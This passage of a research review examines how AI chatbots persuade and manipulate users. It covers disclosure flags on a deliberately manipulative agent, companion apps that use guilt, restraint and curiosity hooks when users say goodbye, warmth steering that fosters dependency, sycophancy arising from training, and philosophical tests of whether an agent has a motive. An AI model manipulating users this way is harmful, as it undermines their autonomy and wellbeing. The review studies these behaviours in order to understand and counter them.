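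Planned reliance fell less than trust in the agent's intentions. This may be because users were asked only whether they would follow "at least some" of the advice, and a person can reasonably distrust an adviser but still follow one good suggestion. Some users may also have failed to act on what they had learned.

### What users did after they saw the flags

Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from users who had the flags. Users did not resist in 40.5% of these messages, and they questioned the agent's motives in only 4.6%. They disputed the substance of its advice about six times as often, as when one user wrote "Provide citations."

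The count makes users look more passive than they were, because it includes messages sent before the first flag appeared. Conversations averaged about eight user messages, and the first flag came after the agent's third reply. Even if every challenge to the agent's motives came after the flag, they would make up only about 7% of the later messages.

These users barely moved towards the agent's objective, so their silence about its motives did not mean that the flags had failed. A user who has understood the flag may see no point in accusing a machine. Users who challenged the agent's motives more often did not clearly move less than others. Those who disputed its claims or expressed doubt did move less, but people who were already hard to persuade would also have argued more.

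The experiment combined tags, explanations, a tutorial and a running summary, so it cannot show which of them mattered. The single interruption might account for most of the effect, as Orchinik and Rand's simple warning would suggest. Participants also had to send at least seven messages, so the study tested how well people resist an agent they cannot leave, although leaving may be the safest response.

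Flags during the conversation reduced the agent's influence more than learning about its aim afterwards did, so timing, or the detail of the flags, seems to have made a difference. At the end, Smith and colleagues told everyone that the agent had been manipulative and what its aim had been. Planned reliance in the group without flags then dropped from 4.24 to 3.63, which was still higher than the 3.23 that the group with flags had reported before this explanation.

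### Is the fall in trust a harm or a correction?

In the experiment with flags, the agent was working against its users, so people who lost trust in its intentions were correcting a mistake. The worrying figure is the 5.02 out of 7 from the group without flags. Participants' trust in AI assistants in general also fell in both groups by the end of the study, and this is harder to judge. For example, agreement that AI assistants are honest about what they are trying to do fell from 5.03 to 4.52 without flags and from 4.83 to 4.26 with them. Belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind fell clearly only in the group with flags, from 4.61 to 4.18.

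Smith and colleagues attribute the general decline to contact with a manipulative agent. But they measured it after telling everyone about the manipulation, and nobody in the study talked to an honest agent, so the explanation alone could have caused the decline. Orchinik and Rand's warnings lowered general trust in AI by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be chance. Warning people that AI can persuade does not seem to make them distrust AI in general, but discovering that an AI has just manipulated them might.

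Whether a general loss of trust is justified depends on how many assistants behave this way. Learning about one manipulative agent corrects the mistaken belief that no chatbot ever has a hidden aim. But researchers built that agent to manipulate, so people who conclude from it that ordinary assistants do the same may have overcorrected.

The policy chatbot is a harder case, because most of what it said was true. An automated check rated 95.7% of its 12,681 factual claims as accurate. Disclosing its intent may therefore have made people learn less from good information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that governments and other institutions may want to inform people through chatbots, and that being open about persuasion could turn the public against them. But true statements can still mislead, and the chatbot's task was to argue for one side.

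The right comparison is with people's opinions after a balanced conversation. If hearing both sides would have moved them by about 6 points, the intent disclosure brought them close to where they should have been. If it would have moved them by 12, the disclosure made them too sceptical, and if it would not have moved them at all, the disclosure did not make them sceptical enough. The experiment had no balanced chatbot, so we can't tell which of these is true.

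None of these experiments put a persuasion warning on an honest agent, one with no persuasive aim. Doing so would also have tested whether warnings help people tell good advice from bad. The flags in Smith and colleagues' study were based on the agent's own plan for each reply, which included any tactic it intended to use. A real product would have to infer that intent from the text, and even human annotators agreed only moderately about which replies were manipulative.

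A detector of manipulation could flag more honest assistants than manipulative ones. If one assistant in 20 is manipulative, and the detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the honest ones, it would flag 40 manipulative and 95 honest assistants out of every 1,000. If each flag lowered trust by 1.5 points, most of the lost trust would be in honest assistants, and their users might ignore sound advice to see a doctor.

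There is some evidence that people can learn to be more selective. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise in which participants role-played the training of a language model. The exercise improved their understanding of AI without lowering their trust in it. Participants did not reject everything an AI recommended, and they seemed to view ethical recommendations more favourably. Selectivity is a better goal than resistance alone, because a user could resist persuasion by ignoring every chatbot.

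### Would disclosure work outside an experiment?

All these experiments tested a person's first encounter with a notice in a single session. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that people who see the same banner every day may stop reading it. In their study, everyone had to wait ten seconds before continuing, yet about a fifth of those who saw the intent disclosure could not correctly recall it minutes later. The interface with flags may lose its effect more slowly because its tags respond to what the agent has just said, but that also needs to be tested over weeks.

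Operators' incentives are a more serious obstacle. In the experiments, researchers wrote the disclosures and had no reason to lie. A real campaign that admitted "this chatbot has instructions to change your opinion" could expect to lose about half of its influence and some of its reputation, while a rival that called its chatbot an information service would lose neither. Voluntary disclosure would therefore put honest operators at a disadvantage. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that intent disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

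False disclosures might also do more harm than no disclosure. Once users expect every persuasive chatbot to disclose its aim, they may relax when they see no warning, or when they see a line such as "Here to support your wellbeing". None of these experiments tested whether a reassuring notice makes a persuasive agent more influential.

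## Does suspected manipulation make people leave?

People who learn that an agent has a bad motive usually trust it less, but the operator loses little if they keep using it. We can learn almost nothing about leaving from the experiments described so far, because researchers paid participants to finish a session. Research on companion apps such as Replika is more relevant because it examines what happens when users say they are about to go. Manipulative replies keep people talking slightly longer, and the cruder ones also make people say they would give up the app. None of the studies below followed users until they left.

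### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the window. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and found at least one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. The share exceeded half in some of the longest conversations. They conclude that more engaged users say goodbye more often. But they searched whole conversations, so longer ones also had more chances to contain a match.

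They then audited six apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two coders looked for six tactics in the replies: saying the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something they would miss, claiming to be hurt, pressing for an answer, ignoring the goodbye, and acting as if the user needed permission to go. At least one tactic appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. None appeared in replies from Flourish, a wellness app.

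Across all six apps, the share was 31%. The paper's abstract gives 37% for all 1,200 farewells, but 37% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish.

Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium add-ons at the time, which fits the idea that apps try to keep users from leaving when they earn money from attention. But one app is weak evidence. Chai carried advertising and sold add-ons, yet it used the tactics less than half as often as Replika, which carried no ads.

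The audit also does not show why the apps behaved this way or what objective they were assigned, because it documented only their behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues say the tactics could come from training, developers' instructions or an unplanned side effect. For PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a possessive character may cling to the user because somebody wrote it that way.

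### What people did after the reply

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion chatbot based on GPT-4, and then send a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit, chosen at random. Participants could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes. They did not know they would earn more for staying.

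In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on a fictional app. The exchange ended with either one of the same five lines or "Okay. That's all for now". They rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. The last two columns of the table come from these readers, who never chatted with the companion.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) | Negative word of mouth (0–100) |
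|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 | 35.5 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 | 35.6 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm, "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 | 67.3 |
| Pressure: "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 | 52.0 |
| Too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 | 39.2 |
| Neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 | 62.1 |

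All five manipulative lines made people send more messages and stay longer. De Freitas and colleagues report an increase of up to 14 times for the hook. The multiple is so large because people hardly ever wrote again after an ordinary farewell. The hook added about three and a half messages and 82 seconds. Those messages averaged five words, half the length of messages in the other groups. Participants had to reply to find out what Jessie was holding back.

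Many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which the participant had sent at least one more message. In 75% of them, the participant said again that they were leaving. One wrote "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", which would count as engagement if engagement were measured by number of messages. About 43% replied politely, 31% out of curiosity and 15% with discomfort or annoyance. Even among people whose arm Jessie had pretended to grab, more than 40% were polite, and one suggested talking again that evening.

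De Freitas and colleagues conclude that curiosity and anger kept people in the conversation, while enjoyment did not. The evidence for curiosity is good. In another experiment with 1,160 people, those randomly assigned to receive the hook were 15 to 18 points more curious, out of 100, than those who received an ordinary farewell, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than the others did. The evidence for anger is weaker because it is a correlation between how angry people remembered feeling and how much they wrote. Someone who had just argued with a chatbot might well remember being angrier at the start than they were.

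The hook worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it did not depend on a long acquaintance. But both conversations were very short compared with months of daily use, and tactics that rely on guilt might become more effective over that time.

### Which tactics made people want to quit

The hook kept people longest and did not increase their intention to quit. Restraint, pressure and neglect all increased both the intention to quit and the wish to warn others. One possible explanation is that people recognised these three tactics as manipulation but missed the hook. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, quotes De Freitas as saying that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when an app uses the fear of missing out.

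Readers still rated all five lines, including the hook, as more manipulative than the plain farewell. They apparently noticed that the hook was a trick but did not hold it against the app, perhaps because the hook was polite. Being asked directly about manipulation may also have made them notice more than they would have in a real chat.

The hook may also increase people's intention to quit in a way this experiment could not detect, because the comparison message, "Okay. That's all for now", is rather cold. Readers who saw that message rated their intention to quit close to the middle of the scale. If a kinder farewell had scored 35, the hook's 43 would have looked like an increase.

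De Freitas (2026), in the abstract of a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, adds that perceiving manipulative intent acts as a cognitive defence, suppressing engagement driven by curiosity. If so, a hook works less well once a user recognises it. However, people who were not curious in the first place may also judge the message more harshly, so a correlation alone would not show that recognising manipulation protects users.

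A tactic can increase use today and also make people want to quit later, because the message count measures a reaction within seconds, while the intention to quit reflects a judgement about the app as a whole. When the companion role-plays grabbing a user's arm, the user can reply "weirdo..." straight away and delete the app at the weekend. Reactance would explain both responses, since arguing and leaving are both ways to regain the freedom to go.

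This difference in timing makes the cruder tactics look better to an operator than they are. Suppose a user normally sends 30 messages per session. The restraint line adds about 1.4, or 4.5%. If the line also shortens the average customer's time with the app by more than about 4%, the operator gets fewer messages in total. But a one-week test would show only the gain, because most of the departures would come later.

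It is unclear whether people would actually leave. Readers only imagined quitting, because of one line, an app they had never used. Someone who had talked with the app for a year might forgive the line or take it as affection. The two experiments also had different participants, so there is no direct evidence that the users who stay longer today are the ones who will leave.

Unprompted Reddit posts suggest that the negative word of mouth is real, although they appeared in a forum for people who take part in paid studies. After the experiment with Jessie, a participant posted a screenshot there, and others described the chatbot as "clingy" and "possessive". One said it reminded them of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

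### Liking an AI less and wanting it more

An AI companion can also keep users through warmth alone. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied this over four weeks in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship by joking, expressing emotions, claiming to have had experiences, confiding in the user and showing an interest in their bond. They did not mention motives to participants or ask about manipulation.

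They did this with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a language model's activations, the internal values it computes while producing text. They trained the vector on pairs of warm and cold replies, so that adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the cold one more likely. If *a* is the model's usual activation at one layer and *v* is the vector, the altered activation is *a* + λ*v*. The multiplier λ ranges from −1 for the coldest version to +1 for the warmest, and 0 leaves the model, Llama-3.1-70B, unaltered. A written instruction would have been easier to apply, but in tests, users could largely undo it by asking the AI to behave differently, while the vector's effect persisted despite such requests.

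Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of an AI, ranging from cold to warm. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or UK policy. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. The warm versions were never clearly more helpful.

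Attachment showed the opposite pattern. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. The warm versions made people sadder by 6 points on average, and sadness rose over the month in every group, slightly faster with higher doses. At the end, people who had used a warm version were also about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship. Yet they felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, and their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had used a cold version.

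Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of 0.5, not in the warmest version. The vector also made the model more sycophantic, so some of these effects may come from flattery rather than warmth.

Kirk and colleagues compare the pattern to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they like less and less. They put 23% of participants in a "dependency" group, whose attachment rose while their liking fell. But attachment rose for 68% of all participants and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would have shown both by coincidence if the two were unrelated. The comparison between versions is better evidence than the 23% figure. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more fell into the dependency group.

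The sadness is also hard to interpret. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and some may have been sorry to lose the routine or the payments. Kirk and colleagues therefore also let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. After a month, 44% did so. The published odds ratio implies a figure of roughly 28% among people who had talked to the AI only once, but participants were not randomly assigned to one session or a month of them. Overall, the rate of goodbyes did not clearly differ between the warm and cold versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

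An operator should not assume, then, that users who enjoy a companion less are about to leave. But the study could not observe ordinary departures, because all the participants were paid £12 an hour. About 91% of those who began the conversations finished the month, with no difference between versions.

A smaller study suggests that warmth does not necessarily increase trust. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 52 people at a Singapore university talk to ChatGPT as a friend for five days and keep a journal for five days, in random order. Participants rated AI as more empathetic and more lifelike after talking to ChatGPT than after journaling. Ho and colleagues had also predicted more trust, but their abstract does not include it among the increases.

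The study's trust scale probably would not have detected a change in perceived benevolence anyway, because it used statements about ability, such as "The AI is very reliable". A person can feel that ChatGPT understands them without thinking it gets more answers right. The comparison also has no baseline, because participants answered the questions only after each week.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

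In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to some US users of ChatGPT's free and Go plans. ZDNet Korea's *오픈AI, 챗GPT 광고 두 달 만에 1억 달러 돌파* reports that the ads appear in a separate space below the answer and that OpenAI keeps them away from politics, health and mental health. Anthropic, maker of the rival assistant Claude, used its first Super Bowl campaign to argue that AI should be a trustworthy helper, not a tool for persuading people.

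Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* describes an Ipsos poll of 1,085 US adults, in which 63% agreed that ads would make them trust AI search results less and 24% disagreed. Some users said they would leave. Digiday's *As ChatGPT’s growth slows, ads look like the next risky move* quotes one Reddit user as saying, "First ad I see I make the switch". These are predictions, and most respondents had not yet used the product with ads.

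Net sentiment in public discussion rose from −17.9% at launch to 49.3% by mid-April, according to an analysis by the research firm Pulsar cited in Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress*. But some of the strongest positive voices came from marketing and business, so the rise may reflect advertisers' enthusiasm more than users' acceptance.

The data on actual use are mixed. In March, OpenAI's page about testing ads in ChatGPT, *Ittestjar tar-reklami f'ChatGPT* (2026), reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" but did not define those metrics. An average across all users can also obscure a drop in trust among those who saw ads. ZDNet Korea reports that fewer than 20% of eligible users saw an ad on a given day. If seeing one lowered trust by 5 points that day, the average would fall by less than a point.

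Digiday also cites estimates from the analytics firm Apptopia that daily users spent an average of 25.2 minutes in ChatGPT on 2 March and 20.6 on 11 May, a fall of 18.3%. Time per user had been broadly stable in the first weeks of advertising, and Digiday says the data do not suggest a direct link between the ads and the fall. An influx of casual users could lower the average but cannot fully explain the fall, because the heaviest tenth of users also spent 14.5% less time.

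Meanwhile, OpenAI's annualised advertising revenue passed $100 million within six weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that it had reached $1 billion by the end of August, and that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. Evidently users did not leave en masse. But revenue depends on how many advertisers and countries join, and a growing service can still lose people who would otherwise have stayed.

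None of these figures comes from a comparison between users randomly chosen to see ads and users who were not, so they can't show whether advertising raised or lowered trust or use. OpenAI could find out by withholding ads from a random group for several months and comparing how often that group and other users return.

Even a clear result would apply only to advertising that users can see. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes an ad-selection system that runs separately from the one that writes the replies. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot did the selling in its replies. Users who tolerate a labelled ad under an answer may react very differently if they find that someone has paid for the answer itself.

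### Why people might stay

The simplest reason people keep using an agent they suspect of manipulation is that it is still useful. They can doubt its motives and check what it tells them, a kind of coping that Friestad and Wright described. In a UK survey reported in the ResponseSource press release *ChatGPT helps consumers discover new brands*, 79% of people who use AI tools check other sources before trusting them. For these people, suspicion makes an assistant more work to use, but using one may still be quicker than doing without.

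National surveys seem to show that AI use and distrust are both widespread, but these totals don't show how many users are distrustful. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* reports Pew Research Center findings that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, and that about six in ten adults are not confident that companies will use AI responsibly. Distrustful users could make up as little as 9% of adults if nearly everyone who avoids chatbots is also distrustful. The share is probably larger, because adults under 30 are the most worried about AI, while most people who avoid chatbots are 50 or older.

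Habit and effort also affect whether people leave. Digiday quotes a Reddit user who admitted to staying with ChatGPT out of "laziness" about comparing the options. It also mentions a small survey of 117 ChatGPT users, in which 71% were unhappy that OpenAI used their data for training, but only 40% of those unhappy users immediately switched the setting off. If most people who object do not change one setting, few are likely to move to another service.

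With companions, attachment can replace trust as the reason to return. Gulati and Oliver argue that chatbots win trust through design features such as fluent language, politeness and apparent attention, rather than by proving reliable. Those features remain after a user learns about the operator's motives. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* presents De Freitas's view that attachment theory best explains these relationships. His paper describes companions as targets of caregiving as well as attachment, so some users may stay because they feel needed. The farewell experiment offers little support for this, since guilt did not explain why people kept writing to Jessie. However, they had known her for only 15 minutes.

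Attachment also leaves users with fewer alternatives. Someone who dislikes the ads in ChatGPT can ask Gemini or Claude the same question, but a lonely user of a companion app cannot easily move the companion's personality and their shared history to another app, and may have nobody else to talk to at night.

Finally, users may blame the company and forgive the agent. De Freitas and colleagues note that some users described something like grief when Replika's operator removed erotic role-play from the app. A person in that position can be furious with the company and still want the companion back. In the experiment with the voucher-selling robot, suspicion of the company had no clear effect on how people rated the robot.

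Readers in the farewell experiment rated the fictional company's legal liability at 76 out of 100 when the companion grabbed the user's arm, compared with 58 after the plain farewell. But De Freitas and colleagues did not ask readers how they would divide the blame between the company and the companion. Knowing this would help to predict who leaves, because a user who thinks the company made the companion say something manipulative has a reason to complain to the company but also a reason to stay with the companion.

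## Is an apparent motive in the behaviour, the framing or the user's expectation?

A Replika user who is furious with the company but wants the companion back blames the company for a bad motive and excuses the companion, while someone who deletes the app because "it only wants my money" blames the app. A motive might lie in the agent's behaviour, with the people who built, instructed or described the agent, or only in the user's mind. There are serious arguments for all three answers, but each has flaws.

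### A motive as a pattern in behaviour

1. A system has a motive if assuming that motive predicts its behaviour reliably, and better than any simpler assumption does.
2. The assumption that certain chatbots are trying to sell something predicts their behaviour in this way.
3. Those chatbots therefore have a motive to sell.

Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of the idea that predictive success is enough. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. On the physical stance, we work from its material and the laws of physics. On the design stance, we assume it will do what it was built to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. On the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and desire in its position, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. For Dennett,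 to have beliefs and desires is just to be reliably predictable in this third way.

This seems to count too many things as having beliefs and desires. Dennett's own example is a lectern, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. Everyone already knew the lectern would stay where it was, so the description adds no predictive power. A thermostat is a closer case, but engineers could attach the same device to a water tank or a train, so its few states are barely "about" temperature. Dennett thinks such states become more definite as a system gains more ways of sensing the world and acting on it. A chatbot has far more of these than a thermostat and far fewer than a person.

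Another difficulty is that a motive may seem to depend on who is looking. A user can predict the mental-health chatbot's next move only by asking what it is trying to achieve, while its operator can read the instruction to sell and rely on the design stance. Dennett replies that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that its success or failure is "perfectly objective". He imagines Martians who can calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics. They would still miss something real if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Similarly, an engineer who could trace every calculation inside a chatbot might not notice that a discount, a remark about relapse and a sad goodbye all lead to the same purchase.

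### What would the chatbot do if it already had the result?

To tell whether a chatbot is trying to sell something, we need to separate its aims from its side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent counterfactually: an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once that action was also guaranteed to cause the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would no longer want the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still want it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knew it would burn.

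In symbols, let π be the agent's policy (its rule for choosing what to do), π′ some alternative policy, U whatever the agent is trying to maximise, and E the expected value. The agent intends the outcomes Y if

E(U under π) ≤ E(U under π′, with Y fixed as it would have been under π)

and if fixing fewer outcomes, or fixing them in fewer circumstances, would not be enough.

Suppose the mental-health chatbot maximises upgrades. Out of 100 users, a plain description of the paid plan persuades 10 to upgrade, and a warning about relapse persuades the same 10 and 20 more. If those 20 were guaranteed to upgrade whichever message they saw, both messages would produce 30 upgrades and the chatbot would have no reason to prefer the warning. It therefore chose the warning over the description to cause those 20 upgrades, not the other 10, which would have happened with either message.

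Observers cannot directly see what a real language model maximises, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. An observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change in its environment and abandons a policy only when it gains by doing so. In one demonstration, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the goal of making a user say "banana". It stopped hinting when the user had already said the word, but continued when the user said "apple".

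To apply this test to the sale of the paid plan, one has to change the reason for the purchase. Telling the chatbot that the user has already bought the plan would not distinguish a chatbot pursuing the sale itself from one that recommends the plan purely for the user's health, because both would stop recommending it. On Ward and colleagues' account, an agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means, as a robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, so both chatbots intend the purchase.

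| What changes | Chatbot that recommends the plan for revenue | Chatbot that recommends the plan for the user's health |
|---|---|---|
| The user has already bought the plan | Stops recommending it | Stops recommending it |
| The user already has free, effective therapy | Keeps recommending it | Stops recommending it |
| The operator gives this user the option to join for free | Loses its reason to recommend it | Keeps recommending it |

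The table also helps answer the objection that the same words can serve different aims. "Some people relapse after they stop" could come from either chatbot, and a single transcript cannot show which. But on this argument, the motive lies in what the agent would do across many situations, including some that never arise. If two interpretations predicted its behaviour equally well in all of them, Dennett would accept that there may be no fact about which is correct. Many people would resist that conclusion about a human salesman, who surely knows privately what he wants.

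In practice, an intervention can change more than the outcome it is meant to secure. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The added sentence may have made the model recognise what the text was, in which case it had not intended to teach anyone. Or it may have changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, in which case perhaps the model had intended to teach the user. Similarly, a user who says "I already have the plan" also reveals that they are a paying customer, and a chatbot might change its tone for that reason alone. Ward and colleagues also admit that it is unclear how far language models meet the assumption of optimal behaviour. A changed reply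 is evidence of an aim, but other explanations have to be ruled out first.

### A motive on loan from the operator

1. A motive belongs to someone who wants a result and can answer for pursuing it.
2. A chatbot cannot do either, and its apparent aims come from the people who trained or instructed it.
3. The motive is therefore theirs, and the chatbot only carries it.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, supports the claim that chatbots lack motives of their own. He distinguishes intrinsic intentionality, in which a thought is about something for the thinker, from derived intentionality, in which a thing is about something only because people interpret it that way. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only in the derived sense, so a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake. Keshet puts language models in the same category. They calculate probabilities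 for the next piece of text and sample from them, so he attributes the variation in their replies to chance rather than choice. On this view, the subscription chatbot, like a brochure, has no greed of its own.

Attributing the motive to the operator also explains how a visible sales pitch can hide its intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Radim Belohrad's view that manipulation requires hidden intent but not hidden influence. For example, a user can see that a chatbot is recommending a plan without wondering why the company wants it to.

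However, developers and operators shape what an agent does, while a journalist or experimenter who describes it to users initially changes only what those users expect. The description therefore cannot give the agent a motive. In the 2023 priming experiment, researchers warned people that a chatbot was manipulative, but nobody involved had the motive described in the warning.

A bigger problem is that training can produce tendencies nobody chose. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of an engineer who builds an Instagram algorithm to show people videos that interest them, and measures interest by viewing time. Although the engineer doesn't want to manipulate anyone, the algorithm learns to show extremist propaganda, because people drawn to it and people horrified by it both keep watching.

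Researchers have observed agents pursuing goals that nobody chose for them, although not manipulative ones. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin at the far end of each level. The agent learned to run to the end of the level instead. When researchers put the coin right in front of it, it carried on running, so by the counterfactual test it had not been trying to get the coin. Agents may well learn to influence people in a similar way. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, because its reward tends to depend on what they do.

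The Cardiff post proposes a definition of manipulation that does not require intent. A behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people by bypassing their reasoning, and if this tendency helps to explain why the behaviour exists. The second condition excludes cases like that of Daniel, who is three months sober when he sees a stranger who resembles his ex-partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger's appearance bypassed his reasoning, but the stranger does not look that way because of its effect on Daniel, whereas the algorithm shows propaganda because of its effect on viewers.

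A company seems to adopt the algorithm's aim as its own once it knows what is happening and leaves the system running, so someone who thinks that only people have motives could reply that the motive is the company's from then on. This does not cover the period before anyone noticed, when users were already watching videos they would not have chosen on reflection. If only people's motives count, there was no manipulative motive in that period, even though the influence was the same as it was later.

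### A motive in the mind of the user

1. People attribute different motives to agents that behave identically.
2. If the behaviour is identical, the differences must come from the people.
3. The motive is therefore something that users project onto the agent.

People see motives where there are none. In a classic experiment, people watched shapes moving around a screen and spontaneously described one of them as a bully. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) cite this experiment as background in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, but their own evidence concerns kindness.

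The re-analysis used two experiments in which people searched dangerous locations with a simulated robot. The robot entered first and advised them whether to put on protective gear. Its advice, including its mistakes, followed a fixed script, so people who worked with the same version of the robot got different results only because of their decisions to follow or ignore the advice. Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "The robot is concerned about my welfare" on a seven-point scale.

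People who made more correct decisions thought the robot more benevolent. Among people who followed its advice equally often, each extra correct decision went with a rating 0.13 points higher in the first experiment (199 people, 24 decisions each) and 0.10 points higher in the second (159 people, 45 decisions each). Gurney and colleagues suggest that people's mood may have affected their ratings, or that they may have found it more comfortable to blame the robot than themselves. If users of a mental-health chatbot do the same, those who happen to recover will be more likely to think it cared about them than those who get worse.

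This is a correlation, and careful people might both make better decisions and rate robots more generously. It is also a problem to treat the robot's behaviour as identical for everyone, because it gave everyone the same advice but its mistakes hurt only those who followed its bad advice. In the first experiment, the faulty robot called some dangerous places safe, and anyone who then went in without the gear died in the simulation.

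The published coefficients for the second experiment, +4.522 for the share of correct decisions and −5.211 for the share of advice followed, suggest that this mattered. Someone who ignores a piece of wrong advice makes one more correct decision and follows the robot one time fewer, so the predicted rating rises by (4.522 + 5.211)/45, or 0.22 points. Someone who follows a piece of right advice makes one more correct decision but also follows the robot one more time, so the predicted rating changes by (4.522 − 5.211)/45, or −0.02 points. In the first experiment, the corresponding figures are 0.17 and 0.08. People seem to have judged the robot's kindness largely by whether its mistakes had hurt their results. This is unfair, because the robot gave everyone the same bad advice, but they were still reacting to something it did.

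Even if the behaviour had been identical in every respect, it would not follow that the motive exists only in the observers' minds. Jurors who hear the same evidence can disagree about a defendant's motive because the jurors themselves differ, but the defendant may still have had one.

Projection also cannot explain why different agents have different effects on people who have heard nothing about the agents' motives. Sabour and colleagues randomly assigned people to an agent with a hidden objective or a neutral agent. Those with the hidden-objective agent shifted to harmful purchases about twice as often, though the two groups had no reason to project differently. Even if an effect on purchases is not a motive, projection would explain only why users suspect a motive, not what the agent was doing.

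### Four hard cases

The three answers give the following verdicts on four cases.

| Case | Judged by behaviour | Judged by the operator's aim | Judged by the user's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless agent with a false warning | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Manipulative, if the user believes the warning |
| A flattering agent whose developers meant no harm | Seeks approval, or has a habit | To please users | Usually kind |
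| An honest agent that sells openly | To sell | To sell | To sell, and perhaps to manipulate |
| An agent that turns cold because a suspicious user was cold first | No hostile aim if it only mirrors the user | No hostile aim | Hostile |

The false warning is a strong reason not to use the user's belief as the test of a motive. If belief were the test, the same chatbot would be manipulative for one user and harmless for the next, and any false warning would become true as soon as somebody believed it. Perceived intent is better understood as a fact about the user, though it can still lose the operator a customer or make the user ignore good advice.

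With the flattering agent, it matters whether one asks what the agent would do now or how its behaviour arose. Suppose the people who rated answers during training gave flattering ones higher marks without noticing why. A tester then tells the finished chatbot that the user has already given it top marks. If it continues to flatter, it shows no intention to win approval under Ward and colleagues' test, and the flattery looks like a habit. On the Cardiff account, the flattery could still be manipulative, since it exists partly because it bypassed the raters' judgement. Developers should care which account is correct, even if users do not, because a habit that came from the ratings calls for a change in the ratings.

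An agent can have an aim without being manipulative. A chatbot that announces its sales target has an aim on any of the three views, but on Belohrad's view it is not manipulative, because its intent is in the open. Users' impressions are a poor guide to whether an agent is manipulative, because disclosing its aim can make it seem more so. In the UK policy experiment, people who read about the campaign chatbot's aim rated it as more manipulative than people who did not, although its instructions were the same.

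The last case is the feedback loop that the 2023 experiment could not establish. If this loop occurs, the agent's tone really is cold, but the user is mistaken about the reason, since neither the developer nor the operator wanted it to be.

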